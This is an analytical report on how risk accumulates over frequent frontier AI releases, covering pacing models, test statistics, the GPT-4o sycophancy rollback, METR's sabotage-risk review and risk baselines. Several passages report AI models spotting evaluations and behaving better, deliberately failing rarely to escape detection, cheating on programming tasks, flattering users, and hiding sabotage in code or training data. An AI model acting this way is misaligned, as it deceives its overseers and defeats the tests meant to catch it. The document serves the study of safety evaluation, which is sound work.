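These figures cover the whole industry and are an imperfect count of risky releases. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one too small to be statistically significant, and a model that never took the lead could still be dangerous. Epoch AI's release dates show a similar pace at individual companies. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 in between, an average of one every 52 days. At Anthropic, 73 days passed between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, 70 between 4.6 and 4.7,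 and 42 between 4.7 and 4.8.

When a developer releases models more often, each release may be a smaller advance and so carry less risk, but a per-release limit does not require the risk of each release to fall. Under a limit of 1 per cent, a developer could split an advance that carries a 4 per cent risk into five smaller releases, each of which might pass.

Rules that compare one release with the next can also stop working when releases speed up. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a threshold to detect when AI is greatly accelerating a company's own progress. A company crosses it if its models improve at least five times as fast as a reference rate between two successive releases that are at least three months apart. A company that releases a model every seven weeks could never cross it, however fast its models improved, because its successive releases would be too close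 together. The proposed solution is to compare the new model with one that is at least three months old, even if the company has released others since.

There is a good argument that haste matters less than these yearly figures suggest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a fixed sequence of risky experiments, where the risk of each doesn't depend on when it happens or how many others happen at once. Doing the experiments sooner raises the risk this year and lowers it in later years, but the total stays the same. State risk depends on how long civilisation spends at each dangerous stage, so moving faster can even lower the total by reaching a safer stage sooner. In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that if risky technology already exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero.

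Whether this applies to AI releases depends on what else speeds up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that their result for state risk is about accelerating every technology that affects the danger, including protective ones. A developer that releases models faster does not necessarily speed up its safety research or the repair of other people's software. The total will rise if having less time to learn between releases raises the later pᵢ, or if the developer uses its greater speed to release more models.

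### How pacing models represent the risk

In 2026, as more people called for developers to slow down, several researchers modelled how the pace of development would affect the risk. Many of their numbers come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation. One proposal would limit the existential risk a company may cause each month, for example to 1 per cent. Existential risk here means the risk that AI permanently takes power from humanity and possibly causes its extinction.

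A monthly limit on risk accounts for release frequency, because a company that releases more often must make each release safer. But the total risk still depends on how long the period lasts. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe a month, the probability of a catastrophe would be about 42 per cent after 18 months and 59 per cent after 30. AI Futures Project itself calls the threshold "enormously high" in one sense, and compares it with aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour.

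Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models this period in more detail. It runs from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to an AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. The hazard per month at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the most advanced model, on a scale from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. h(F) is the hazard per month while a model of that capability is in use, and k(F) is the hazard per unit of capability gained. Speed is the capability gained per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards and continues to protect against later models.

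A developer that advances at half the speed spends twice as long at each level of capability, so the risk from time in use doubles while the risk from the advances stays the same. Gan's main scenario has a total hazard of about 1.39, split equally between the two, which gives a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. If safety research achieved nothing, halving the speed would raise the total hazard to about 2.08 and the probability to 87.5 per cent. Slowing down therefore helps only if the developer, or someone else, uses the extra time to remove more risk than the longer exposure adds.

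In the scenario, each month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard, and a 12-month pause at the start reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan took the 40 per cent from AI Futures Project, assumed that a 12-month pause would produce it, and calculated the 8.3 per cent from that, so the result is not independent evidence that a pause works. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

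The 75 per cent, the 18-month period at full speed and the number of companies come from the same source, which offered them "for the sake of example". Gan assumed that the hazard is split equally between the two kinds, and that three quarters of it arises in the upper half of the capability scale, which at full speed takes only the last three months. Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 per cent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

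In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the hazard instead depends on how far the most capable AI model is above a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. There is no risk of disaster until a firm's AI model passes the threshold, and each advance adds no separate risk. Researchers can use mathematical models like these to see which quantities matter and whether each raises or lowers the result, but not to measure how much risk a particular release adds, because the numbers in them are not estimates. The calculations also follow only the most advanced AI model, so an older one that stays in use, or a new one that is no more capable than the last, adds nothing to the total.

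### When accepting each release means accepting the series

A series of releases can be worth accepting despite a high cumulative risk, because the benefits also add up. Suppose each release brings society 2 units of benefit and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a recoverable accident that does 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 1 unit, so the expected gain is 1 unit per release and 10 units over ten releases. Someone who accepts each release for this reason should accept the series, even though the chance of at least one accident is 9.6 per cent.

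The calculation changes if a catastrophe would destroy everything the releases have achieved and prevent any further benefit. Suppose each successful release adds 1 unit of lasting benefit. The hundredth release then has a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1 unit and a 1 per cent chance of losing the 99 units already gained. Its expected gain equals its expected loss, and for every later release the expected loss is greater. A developer that compared only the new model's benefit with its 1 per cent risk would keep releasing models, because that comparison gives the same result every time.

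Ten releases are well short of that limit, so the chance that a catastrophe ends the series does not by itself make it a mistake to judge each release separately. A catastrophe matters more if it would also destroy things that existed before the models. If those things were worth 200 units, even the first release would do more harm than good on average, with an expected loss of 2 units against a gain of less than 1.

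People who agree on all these figures could still disagree about the series, because some dislike risk more than others. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much extinction risk a planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. A planner whose risk aversion is above 1 on a standard scale accepts very little, however fast the growth, while one at 1 or below accepts much more, and the amount depends heavily on the growth rate.

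A developer can also accept the first few releases without accepting all ten, since it can stop. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a developer that learns about a dangerous technology both by using it and by waiting. Using it is risky because the developer cannot undo what it has done, while waiting delays the benefits. Holding back today preserves the option to halt later if the technology proves too dangerous. Being able to stop is an advantage of deciding one release at a time, but only if the warning comes before the catastrophe and the developer acts on it.

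Judging releases together does little to help if the losses fall on people outside the company. Suppose a release earns the company 2 units, and a catastrophe would cost the company 50 units and everyone else 950. At a risk of 1 per cent, the company's expected loss is 0.5 units and the total expected loss is 10. Unless the public gets at least 8 units of benefit from the model, the release does more harm than good on average, but the company still expects to profit. A company that considered only its own interests would approve ten such releases even if it judged them together.

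Competition adds to the risk. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), as in several other models, progress by any firm endangers all of them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares three competing companies with the same three under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. With the same illustrative inputs as before, the competing companies finish the period in 18 months with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the probability is 4.1 per cent. On average, about two thirds of the difference in risk comes from the contest for commercial leadership, and the rest comes from each company counting only its own share of the danger. The common rule still leaves out consumers and everyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies that took some of those losses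 into account would find it easier to agree to slow down.

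## What testing time and trial periods can show

To keep the total risk of a series of releases below a limit, a developer has to know roughly how risky each release is. Much of the reassuring evidence comes from tests and tr
ials in which nothing went wrong. For example, testers send the model thousands of requests without getting a dangerous answer, or a few customers use it for a month without an accident. Statisticians can calculate how much risk such a record rules out, but it provides very little evidence that rare disasters won't happen.

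If a model causes harm with probability p on each use, and uses are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)^n. When p is 3/n, that chance is about 5 per cent. A tester who sees no harm in n trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would cause at least one harm in more than 95 per cent of such tests.

If 10,000 trials produce no harmful events, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 30,000 harmful events. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials cannot show that. To be 95 per cent confident that 100 million uses would produce fewer than one harmful event on average, the developer would need about 300 million trials without a harmful event, three times the number of uses.

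The same calculation works for a trial period, with weeks in place of trials. If harmful events occur at a steady average rate, four weeks with no events rule out only rates above about 0.75 a week, or 39 a year. This bound applies only to the people in the trial. If the full release has 100 times as many users and they use the model in the same way, the bound rises to 75 events a week.

A trial period can reveal common problems but gives little evidence about rare ones. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, the first month would pass without one 99 times out of 100. The developer would need about 25 years without a catastrophe to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the monthly chance was no higher than 1 per cent. Developers can instead look for more frequent warning signs, such as a model's attempts to get around restrictions, but they then need an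 argument that connects the number of warning signs to the chance of a catastrophe.

### When trials differ from real use

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble later use. Both assumptions can fail.

Some failures have rare triggers. If a flaw appears only when a model has access to a company's payment system, running more tests without that access won't find it. Repetition can also make a test look larger than it is. A tester who runs 100 requests 100 times each has 10,000 trials, but if the danger depends mainly on how someone words a request, the effective sample size is closer to 100.

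Attackers also break the assumptions by adapting. They can change a request that fails and try again, and they can repeat and share one that works. A model may therefore go months without giving a harmful answer and then give thousands in a week.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Suppose it detects nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. Only about 1,000 of 10,000 clean trials would then provide any information, so the upper bound would be ten times higher, at 3 in 1,000. If the model detects every test, the trials provide no upper bound. The EU's Code of Practice, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, counts it as "deception" when a model detects an evaluation and underperforms. Under the Code, developers should also show that their test results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test, for example by documenting how the test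 environment differs from the real world.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Even when tests resemble real use, developers cannot run hundreds of millions of them before each release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, looked for a way to learn more from a small number of tests.

Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to a particular request, which they call the request's elicitation probability. An ordinary test records only whether one answer was harmful. If a model refuses a request 999 times out of 1,000 and gives a harmful answer once, the elicitation probability is 0.1 per cent, but the request will usually look safe in a single test.

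Small risks build up over many requests, just as they do over a series of releases. If 100,000 requests each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63 per cent.

Much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test set is unlikely to contain them. Jones and colleagues therefore used extreme value statistics to predict how the highest probability grows with the number of requests. They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For many kinds of data, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended it to the number of requests they expected after release.

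To check the forecasts, the researchers chose 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests for instructions. The researchers measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer to each request. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the scores, was too low 72 per cent of the time.

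The method improves on counting harmful answers because it can reveal the risk of a failure that has not yet happened. But an error of a factor of ten is large for a release decision, since a developer with a limit of 1 per cent could approve a model whose risk was 10 per cent. Some errors were much larger, and the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet instructions for many jobs, such as sales or medical assistance, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They warn that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in less restricted situations.

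The method still assumes that later requests resemble the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, and their forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, whereas widely used models handle billions a day. They suggest that developers keep forecasting after release, using real requests, to estimate how much longer a deployment can run at low risk. This would make a trial period more useful than one that only counted incidents, because the developer could see the risk rising before anything went wrong.

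### Why clean single attempts do not bound a long campaign

Jones and colleagues treat each request as separate, but an AI agent can build on its earlier work. An agent trying to set up its own servers might need to get money, open an account, install software and start a copy of itself. Testers often divide such a task into milestones and run the agent a few times from just before each one. If the agent fails every time, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a clean sheet.

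If a model never finishes a task in testing, that is evidence about single attempts. After release, an agent may make hundreds of attempts, and its chance of eventually finishing the task depends on what it loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the start, it has to pass all the milestones in one run. If it keeps its progress, such as a password it obtained earlier, it needs to pass each milestone only once and can try again whenever it fails.

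Suppose the agent has the same small probability p of passing each of k milestones and makes B attempts, where an attempt means one try at one milestone. While the risk is small and B is large, the chance that it finishes is approximately

B × p^k if every failure erases all progress, and

(B × p)^k / k! if the agent keeps its progress.

With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second.

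Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a published set of tests. In 2024, researchers tested two early Gemini models on a four-milestone task, running each model ten times at each milestone without help, and both models failed every time. Suppose a developer wants 97.5 per cent confidence that the chance of finishing the task is at most 1 per cent. If failures erase all progress, these results are enough for a campaign of 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, they are enough for only 10 attempts.

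The difference between 169 attempts and 10 is large because the test does not rule out a fairly high success rate. At this confidence level, 40 failures are compatible with a success rate of about 8.8 per cent at each milestone. An agent with that rate would have about a 1 per cent chance of finishing within 169 attempts if it restarted after each failure, but more than a 99.9 per cent chance if it kept its progress.

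In longer campaigns, the amount of testing needed depends even more on whether failures erase an agent's progress. To keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, testers would need about 1,200 clean results if failures erase progress and about 16 million if they do not. Developers could reduce the testing they need by designing systems to erase an agent's progress, for instance by deleting its files and cancelling its passwords after each session. But they would have to make sure the agent could not store anything elsewhere.

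All of these figures depend on the assumption that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in use than it was in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. This can easily be false. Suppose one campaign in ten has a faulty security setting that lets the agent pass both milestones of a two-milestone task, and the agent otherwise always fails. Testing each milestone from a fresh start would show a 10 per cent success rate for each. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 per cent, but the true chance of finishing is 10 per cent. An agent may also learn from its failures or find a route that skips a milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that their method does not test for any of this, so a clean test result cannot by itself certify that a deployment is safe.

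### How long testing lasts

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

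Those reports describe OpenAI in early 2025. In August 2026, the company spent more than three weeks on further tests after warning that Astra might be Critical and before confirming that it was.

A longer testing period helps with some tests more than others. A developer can run 10,000 automated tests in an afternoon, and can run many copies of a model at once. More time mainly helps testers design better tests, find out what a model can do with the right tools, and investigate odd results. Testers also need more time to find problems that develop slowly. In a week, they can run 1,000 copies of an agent for seven days each, but they will not find a fault that appears only after a month of continuous work.

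In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and reviews can be much shorter than 30 days. The White House finished its testing framework by the beginning of August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI submitted Astra for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say that a review took place, so the public cannot tell what the testers did.

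The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days as adequate time for most evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code also requires developers to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless they have shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one or cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. In practice, outside evaluators' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 business days.

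Four weeks is long enough to run many tests and repeat those with surprising results, but too short to learn much about harms that build up over months. An evaluator who receives the model four weeks before a fixed launch date may also have little chance of changing the decision to release it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, passed the tests the company relied on most but made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI later acknowledged that this behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health.

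OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how it had tested the update. The results of its automated behaviour tests generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who received the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good results from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

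The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough feedback to know that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and flattery can make people like an answer more. Adding users would have made the measurement more precise without correcting for this. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy a flattering answer but regret following its advice a month later. A longer trial might have caught this, but only if OpenAI had asked about later effects.

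OpenAI may also have missed the problem because it tested several changes to the model's training separately, and each looked beneficial. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the part of training that kept sycophancy in check. Separate approvals thus missed a combined effect, although these were changes within one model rather than several releases.

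The withdrawal is also good evidence for learning about a model's faults from its use. Wide release revealed a fault in two days that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company could quickly replace the model. But the fault was common and easy for users to notice, and OpenAI could mostly stop it by going back to an earlier version. If the update had helped one user in ten million to make a weapon, a weekend of complaints would probably not have revealed it. ChatGPT also had 500 million weekly users at the time, so finding the fault this way exposed a great many people to it.

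OpenAI responded by promising to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let some users try new versions early in an "alpha" phase. These changes address what OpenAI measures, which had mattered more than how much it tested.

### Weeks without a major incident

Outside reviewers have also relied on what happens after release. In February 2026, Anthropic asked METR to review its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations using it. After reading the full report and questioning Anthropic, METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of the model's actions leading to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the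 model for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic demonstration of new abilities.

METR needed this extra evidence because it found weaknesses in the tests. It thought the model could probably recognise many of Anthropic's artificial scenarios, so good behaviour in them was only limited evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. For example, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of METR's runs on one set of long programming tasks.

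Anthropic also had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom said in the end that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said that this was likely or already possible, but they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

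A few weeks of public use help show how capable a model is. Many people try to get impressive results from a new model, so if Opus 4.6 had been far more capable than the tests suggested, somebody would probably have demonstrated it. Public use provides much less evidence about sabotage, which a capable model would try to hide. In its report, Anthropic considered whether the model might leave hidden weaknesses in computer code or corrupt the data used to train later models. Either could go unnoticed for months, and people can mistake a near miss for proof of safety.

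The strength of the evidence from a period without detected harm also depends on how much of the model's use the developer monitors. METR recommended that Anthropic extend monitoring of its programming tool, Claude Code, from 10 per cent of use to nearly all of it. If a developer checks one session in ten at random and finds no harm, its upper bound on the rate of harmful sessions is ten times as high as if it had checked them all and found none.

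Anthropic tried to test whether Opus 4.6 could fail on purpose, but so rarely that testers would never see it. A model with this ability could exploit the 3/n rule by misbehaving once in a million uses. Opus 4.6 did poorly on the test, but Anthropic had not drawn out the model's full ability and did not trust the result.

METR's evidence from public use came only after Anthropic had accepted the risk of releasing the model. That evidence might still inform the next release decision if the next model is similar enough. Anthropic made that argument about Opus 4.6, which it considered similar enough to Opus 4.5 that very different goals were unlikely. METR disagreed because it thought the changes in scale and training were too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to offer strong assurance. A period of use without known problems for one model therefore does not automatically count as part of its successor's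 trial period.

### Choosing the length of a stage

A developer that wants a longer stage before full release has to weigh the benefits of the extra time against the drawbacks of waiting. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the best length for a stage that gives defenders a head start against cyberattacks, such as the one Anthropic created by restricting Mythos Preview.

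In one mathematical model, a developer gives a new AI model to defenders immediately and to everyone else, including attackers, W weeks later. Until then, attackers have only the previous AI model. Defenders have to find a security flaw, write a fix, test it and send it to users, who take another nine weeks to install it everywhere. Attackers only have to find the flaw and build a way to exploit it, or work backwards from the fix once it is public. Each step has a fixed weekly chance of success that depends on the AI model.

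The developer chooses W to maximise

defenders' welfare − (cost of delay per week × W)

A developer should extend the early-access stage for as long as another week's benefit to defenders outweighs the drawbacks of delay. The stage should be shorter when those drawbacks are larger, and if they are large enough, the developer should release to everyone at once. The stage should be longer when the new model is a bigger jump in ability over the old one, because early access is then a greater advantage.

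The estimates for Mythos Preview show why giving defenders a head start could work. With one flaw and both sides using the new model, attackers would need about 7 weeks on average to prepare an attack, and defenders would need about 10 to send out a repair. If attackers had only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, they would need nearly 12 weeks on average. Defenders would then be faster on average, but the times vary so much that they would still finish first only about half the time. In the main calculation, which has two flaws, the best head start lasts 24 weeks and reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth.

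The case for giving defenders some head start is stronger than the case for 168 days. Landolt and colleagues varied the estimated abilities of five successive AI models, and early access for defenders was the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of the calculations. The best length varied much more, and for Mythos Preview it was 84 days when the calculation assumed one flaw instead of two. No calculation assumed more than three flaws, although Mythos Preview had found thousands. To estimate the models' abilities, GPT-5.1 played five experts and converted test scores into weekly chances of success. These simulated experts may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts.

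The loss from delay is even harder to establish. Landolt and colleagues found no public data on it, so they tried a range of values and chose one for which a limited head start is best. They also point out that a developer considers its own loss from waiting, so it may choose a shorter stage than would be best for society. A company that expects a rival to take its customers has much to lose by waiting, even if the public loses little.

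A rival's release could also end the head start. The calculation assumes that attackers stay one generation behind until the developer gives them access, but Epoch AI's ranking has had a new leader about every seven weeks. During a stage of 24 weeks, about three new models might take the lead, and attackers might be able to use one of them. Attackers might also steal the restricted model or get access through a careless partner. Any of these would reduce the benefit of waiting, while the developer would still bear the burden of the delay.

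This calculation cannot set the length of a trial period because it assumes that the developer knows the AI model's abilities from the start and that the model never misbehaves on its own, so the developer learns nothing during the stage. In a trial period, another week is useful for the information it provides, and each week usually provides less than the one before. Extending a trial with no harmful events from four weeks to eight lowers the upper bound from 0.75 harmful events a week to about 0.38, while another four weeks lowers it only to 0.25. If each week of delay is equally harmful, the developer will at some point do better to change what it measures, or to add more varied users despite the extra exposure, than to keep waiting.

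## What the risk is compared with

Testing gives a developer some idea of how dangerous a new model is, and the developer then has to decide whether that is too dangerous. The decision can depend on what the developer compares the model with. In 2019, OpenAI became more willing to release the full GPT-2 after comparing its text with the previous version's. A developer can state a model's risk by itself, or as what the model adds to one of three baselines: a world without modern AI, the developer's previous model, or competitors' models.

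### One model and four comparisons

Suppose a new model could help criminals attack hospitals' computers, and its developer will accept at most two serious attacks a year. Suppose too that the developer knows how many attacks to expect, which no real developer does. Without modern AI, there would be 10 a year. With the new model, there would be 16. Criminals would use the model in 8 of those 16, but would have carried out 2 of the 8 anyway by other means. If the developer's previous model were the only AI available, there would be 15 attacks. If only competitors' models were available, there would be 15.8, and adding the new model would raise the number to 16.

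| What the developer counts | Attacks a year | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks that use the new model | 8 | Withhold |
| Attacks added to a world without modern AI | 6 | Withhold |
| Attacks added to those with its previous model | 1 | Release |
| Attacks added to those with competitors' models | 0.2 | Release |

Changing the comparison changes the decision, even though the model, the criminals and the hospitals stay the same. The developer could avoid this by setting a different limit for each comparison, since a limit of two attacks in total is much stricter than a limit of two more than competitors already make possible. The danger is that the developer will change the comparison but keep the same limit, or promise only that the added risk will be "small".

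Percentages can make an increase harder to judge. A rise from 15 attacks to 16 is an increase of about 7 per cent, which sounds modest whether the harm is common or rare. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase as an absolute amount, because 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 per cent more deaths from shark attacks.

Developers have good reason to use marginal risk because it is often easier to measure than absolute risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are too rare to provide much evidence about absolute probabilities, but that a developer can still compare two situations. For example, researchers can compare what people achieve with a model's help to what they achieve by searching the internet.

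The baseline also depends on the type of harm. Criminals attacked hospitals before modern AI existed, so researchers can estimate how often they would do so without it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports to make such estimates, which experts then check. The paper has no such baseline for loss of control over an AI system. This harm could not happen without AI, so the whole risk counts as an addition.

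A baseline should include only what the decision-maker cannot change. A developer can withdraw its own previous model, so it has little reason to count the example's 15 attacks in its baseline. It cannot withdraw a competitor's model, but a government might be able to restrict both. A comparison that makes sense for one company may therefore be a poor basis for a law or an industry standard.

### How a moving baseline lets risk climb

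When a developer compares each model with the one before, every approval raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the first model carries a 1 per cent risk of a catastrophe each year, and the developer approves any new model that adds no more than 10 per cent to its predecessor's risk. The next model can carry a risk of 1.1 per cent and the one after that 1.21 per cent. After n further releases, the risk can be

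1% × 1.1^n

After twelve releases the risk has risen from 1 per cent to about 3.1 per cent, and after 25 it is nearly 11 per cent, even though the developer has followed its rule every time. At OpenAI's recent pace of one release every 52 days, the first twelve would take about 20 months.

A fixed baseline stops this if the developer also limits the total increase. If every model's risk had to stay within 10 per cent of the original model's, the first successor would pass at 1.1 per cent and the second would fail at 1.21 per cent. If the limit were instead a ceiling of 2 per cent, seven releases would pass and the eighth would fail. The developer could also shrink the allowed increase with each release. If it started at 10 per cent and halved each time, the total rise would stay below 22 per cent. Cumulative risk still grows under any of these yearly limits, so a developer that wants to limit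 the risk over a decade needs a limit for the decade.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same objection to using existing models as the baseline, and warns that the risk could grow exponentially as developers release more models each year. It especially criticises developers that justify releasing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, by comparing it with their last one. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that absolute risk could rise across the industry without anyone detecting it. These warnings describe what a moving baseline permits, not a rise that has been measured. A developer that improves its safeguards quickly enough could release twelve models under the 10 per cent rule and end with less risk than it started with.

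### Which baseline developers use

Alaga and Chen's 2025 paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming people have only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the available models that increase risk the most. The name "pre-AI" is loose, since some AI models were already widely used in 2023, but a baseline with a fixed date does not rise with each new release.

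Alaga and Chen reviewed the safety policies of developers of the most advanced models and found that the developers did not consistently specify which type of baseline they used. Two companies could each describe its new model's marginal risk as low, with one comparing its model to internet search and the other to a competitor's latest model. Readers could not tell from these descriptions which model was more dangerous.

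In the policies that Williams and colleagues examined, the wording affects which other models count in the comparison. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or by implication, to the risk from competitors' models. Amazon compared its models with public research and "existing tools, such as internet search", which might or might not include other AI models, while Microsoft's comparison did include the open-weight models then available.

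Meta's test at that time was whether a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Two equally dangerous models could both fall outside this test if an attacker could use either for the same attack, because the attack would not depend on either one. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

Alaga and Chen mainly worry that a shift to post-AI baselines could make every model look safe while their combined risk became unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it is unacceptably high. A developer could follow the first recommendation today by adding a sentence to each system card. The third is harder because someone must first decide how much total risk is unacceptable.

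Developers have mostly avoided deciding how much risk they will tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent for how well it defined its risk tolerance. If a company stated a fixed tolerance, outsiders could use it to notice when the company weakened its standards. Without one, the company can compare each model with whatever is on the market at the time, and nobody can show that it has accepted more risk than it meant to.

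### What company policies allow

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses more than one baseline. For the threshold on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considers whether a model could replace experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote gives "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of what "otherwise" means. Because this baseline is fixed, a competitor's release in 2026 would not make it harder for an Anthropic model to cross the threshold.

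Anthropic can take competitors into account when deciding whether to go ahead. It calls this a "marginal risk analysis" and defines it as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". When it makes this argument, its policy requires it to acknowledge in its Risk Reports if it considers a model's absolute risk significant, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. It must also analyse the remaining absolute risk for each of its threat models.

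If Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high absolute risk, and it still uses marginal risk to help justify going ahead, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, and what benefits it expects from continuing. It must also report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

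These rules make it harder for Anthropic to report a low marginal risk without disclosing a high absolute one. But the policy does not define "major role", and the approval applies to the Risk Report, not to each release. Anthropic could also disclose a high absolute risk and release the model anyway.

Anthropic used to give competitors less weight. Its original 2023 policy mentioned them only as part of an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. According to IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with British government guidance, one tentative threshold in the early policy instead required the risk of misuse with AI to be roughly the same as without it. In October 2024 Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection.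 The 2026 rewrite dropped both the commitment to pause and the promise to reduce Anthropic's own absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever others did.

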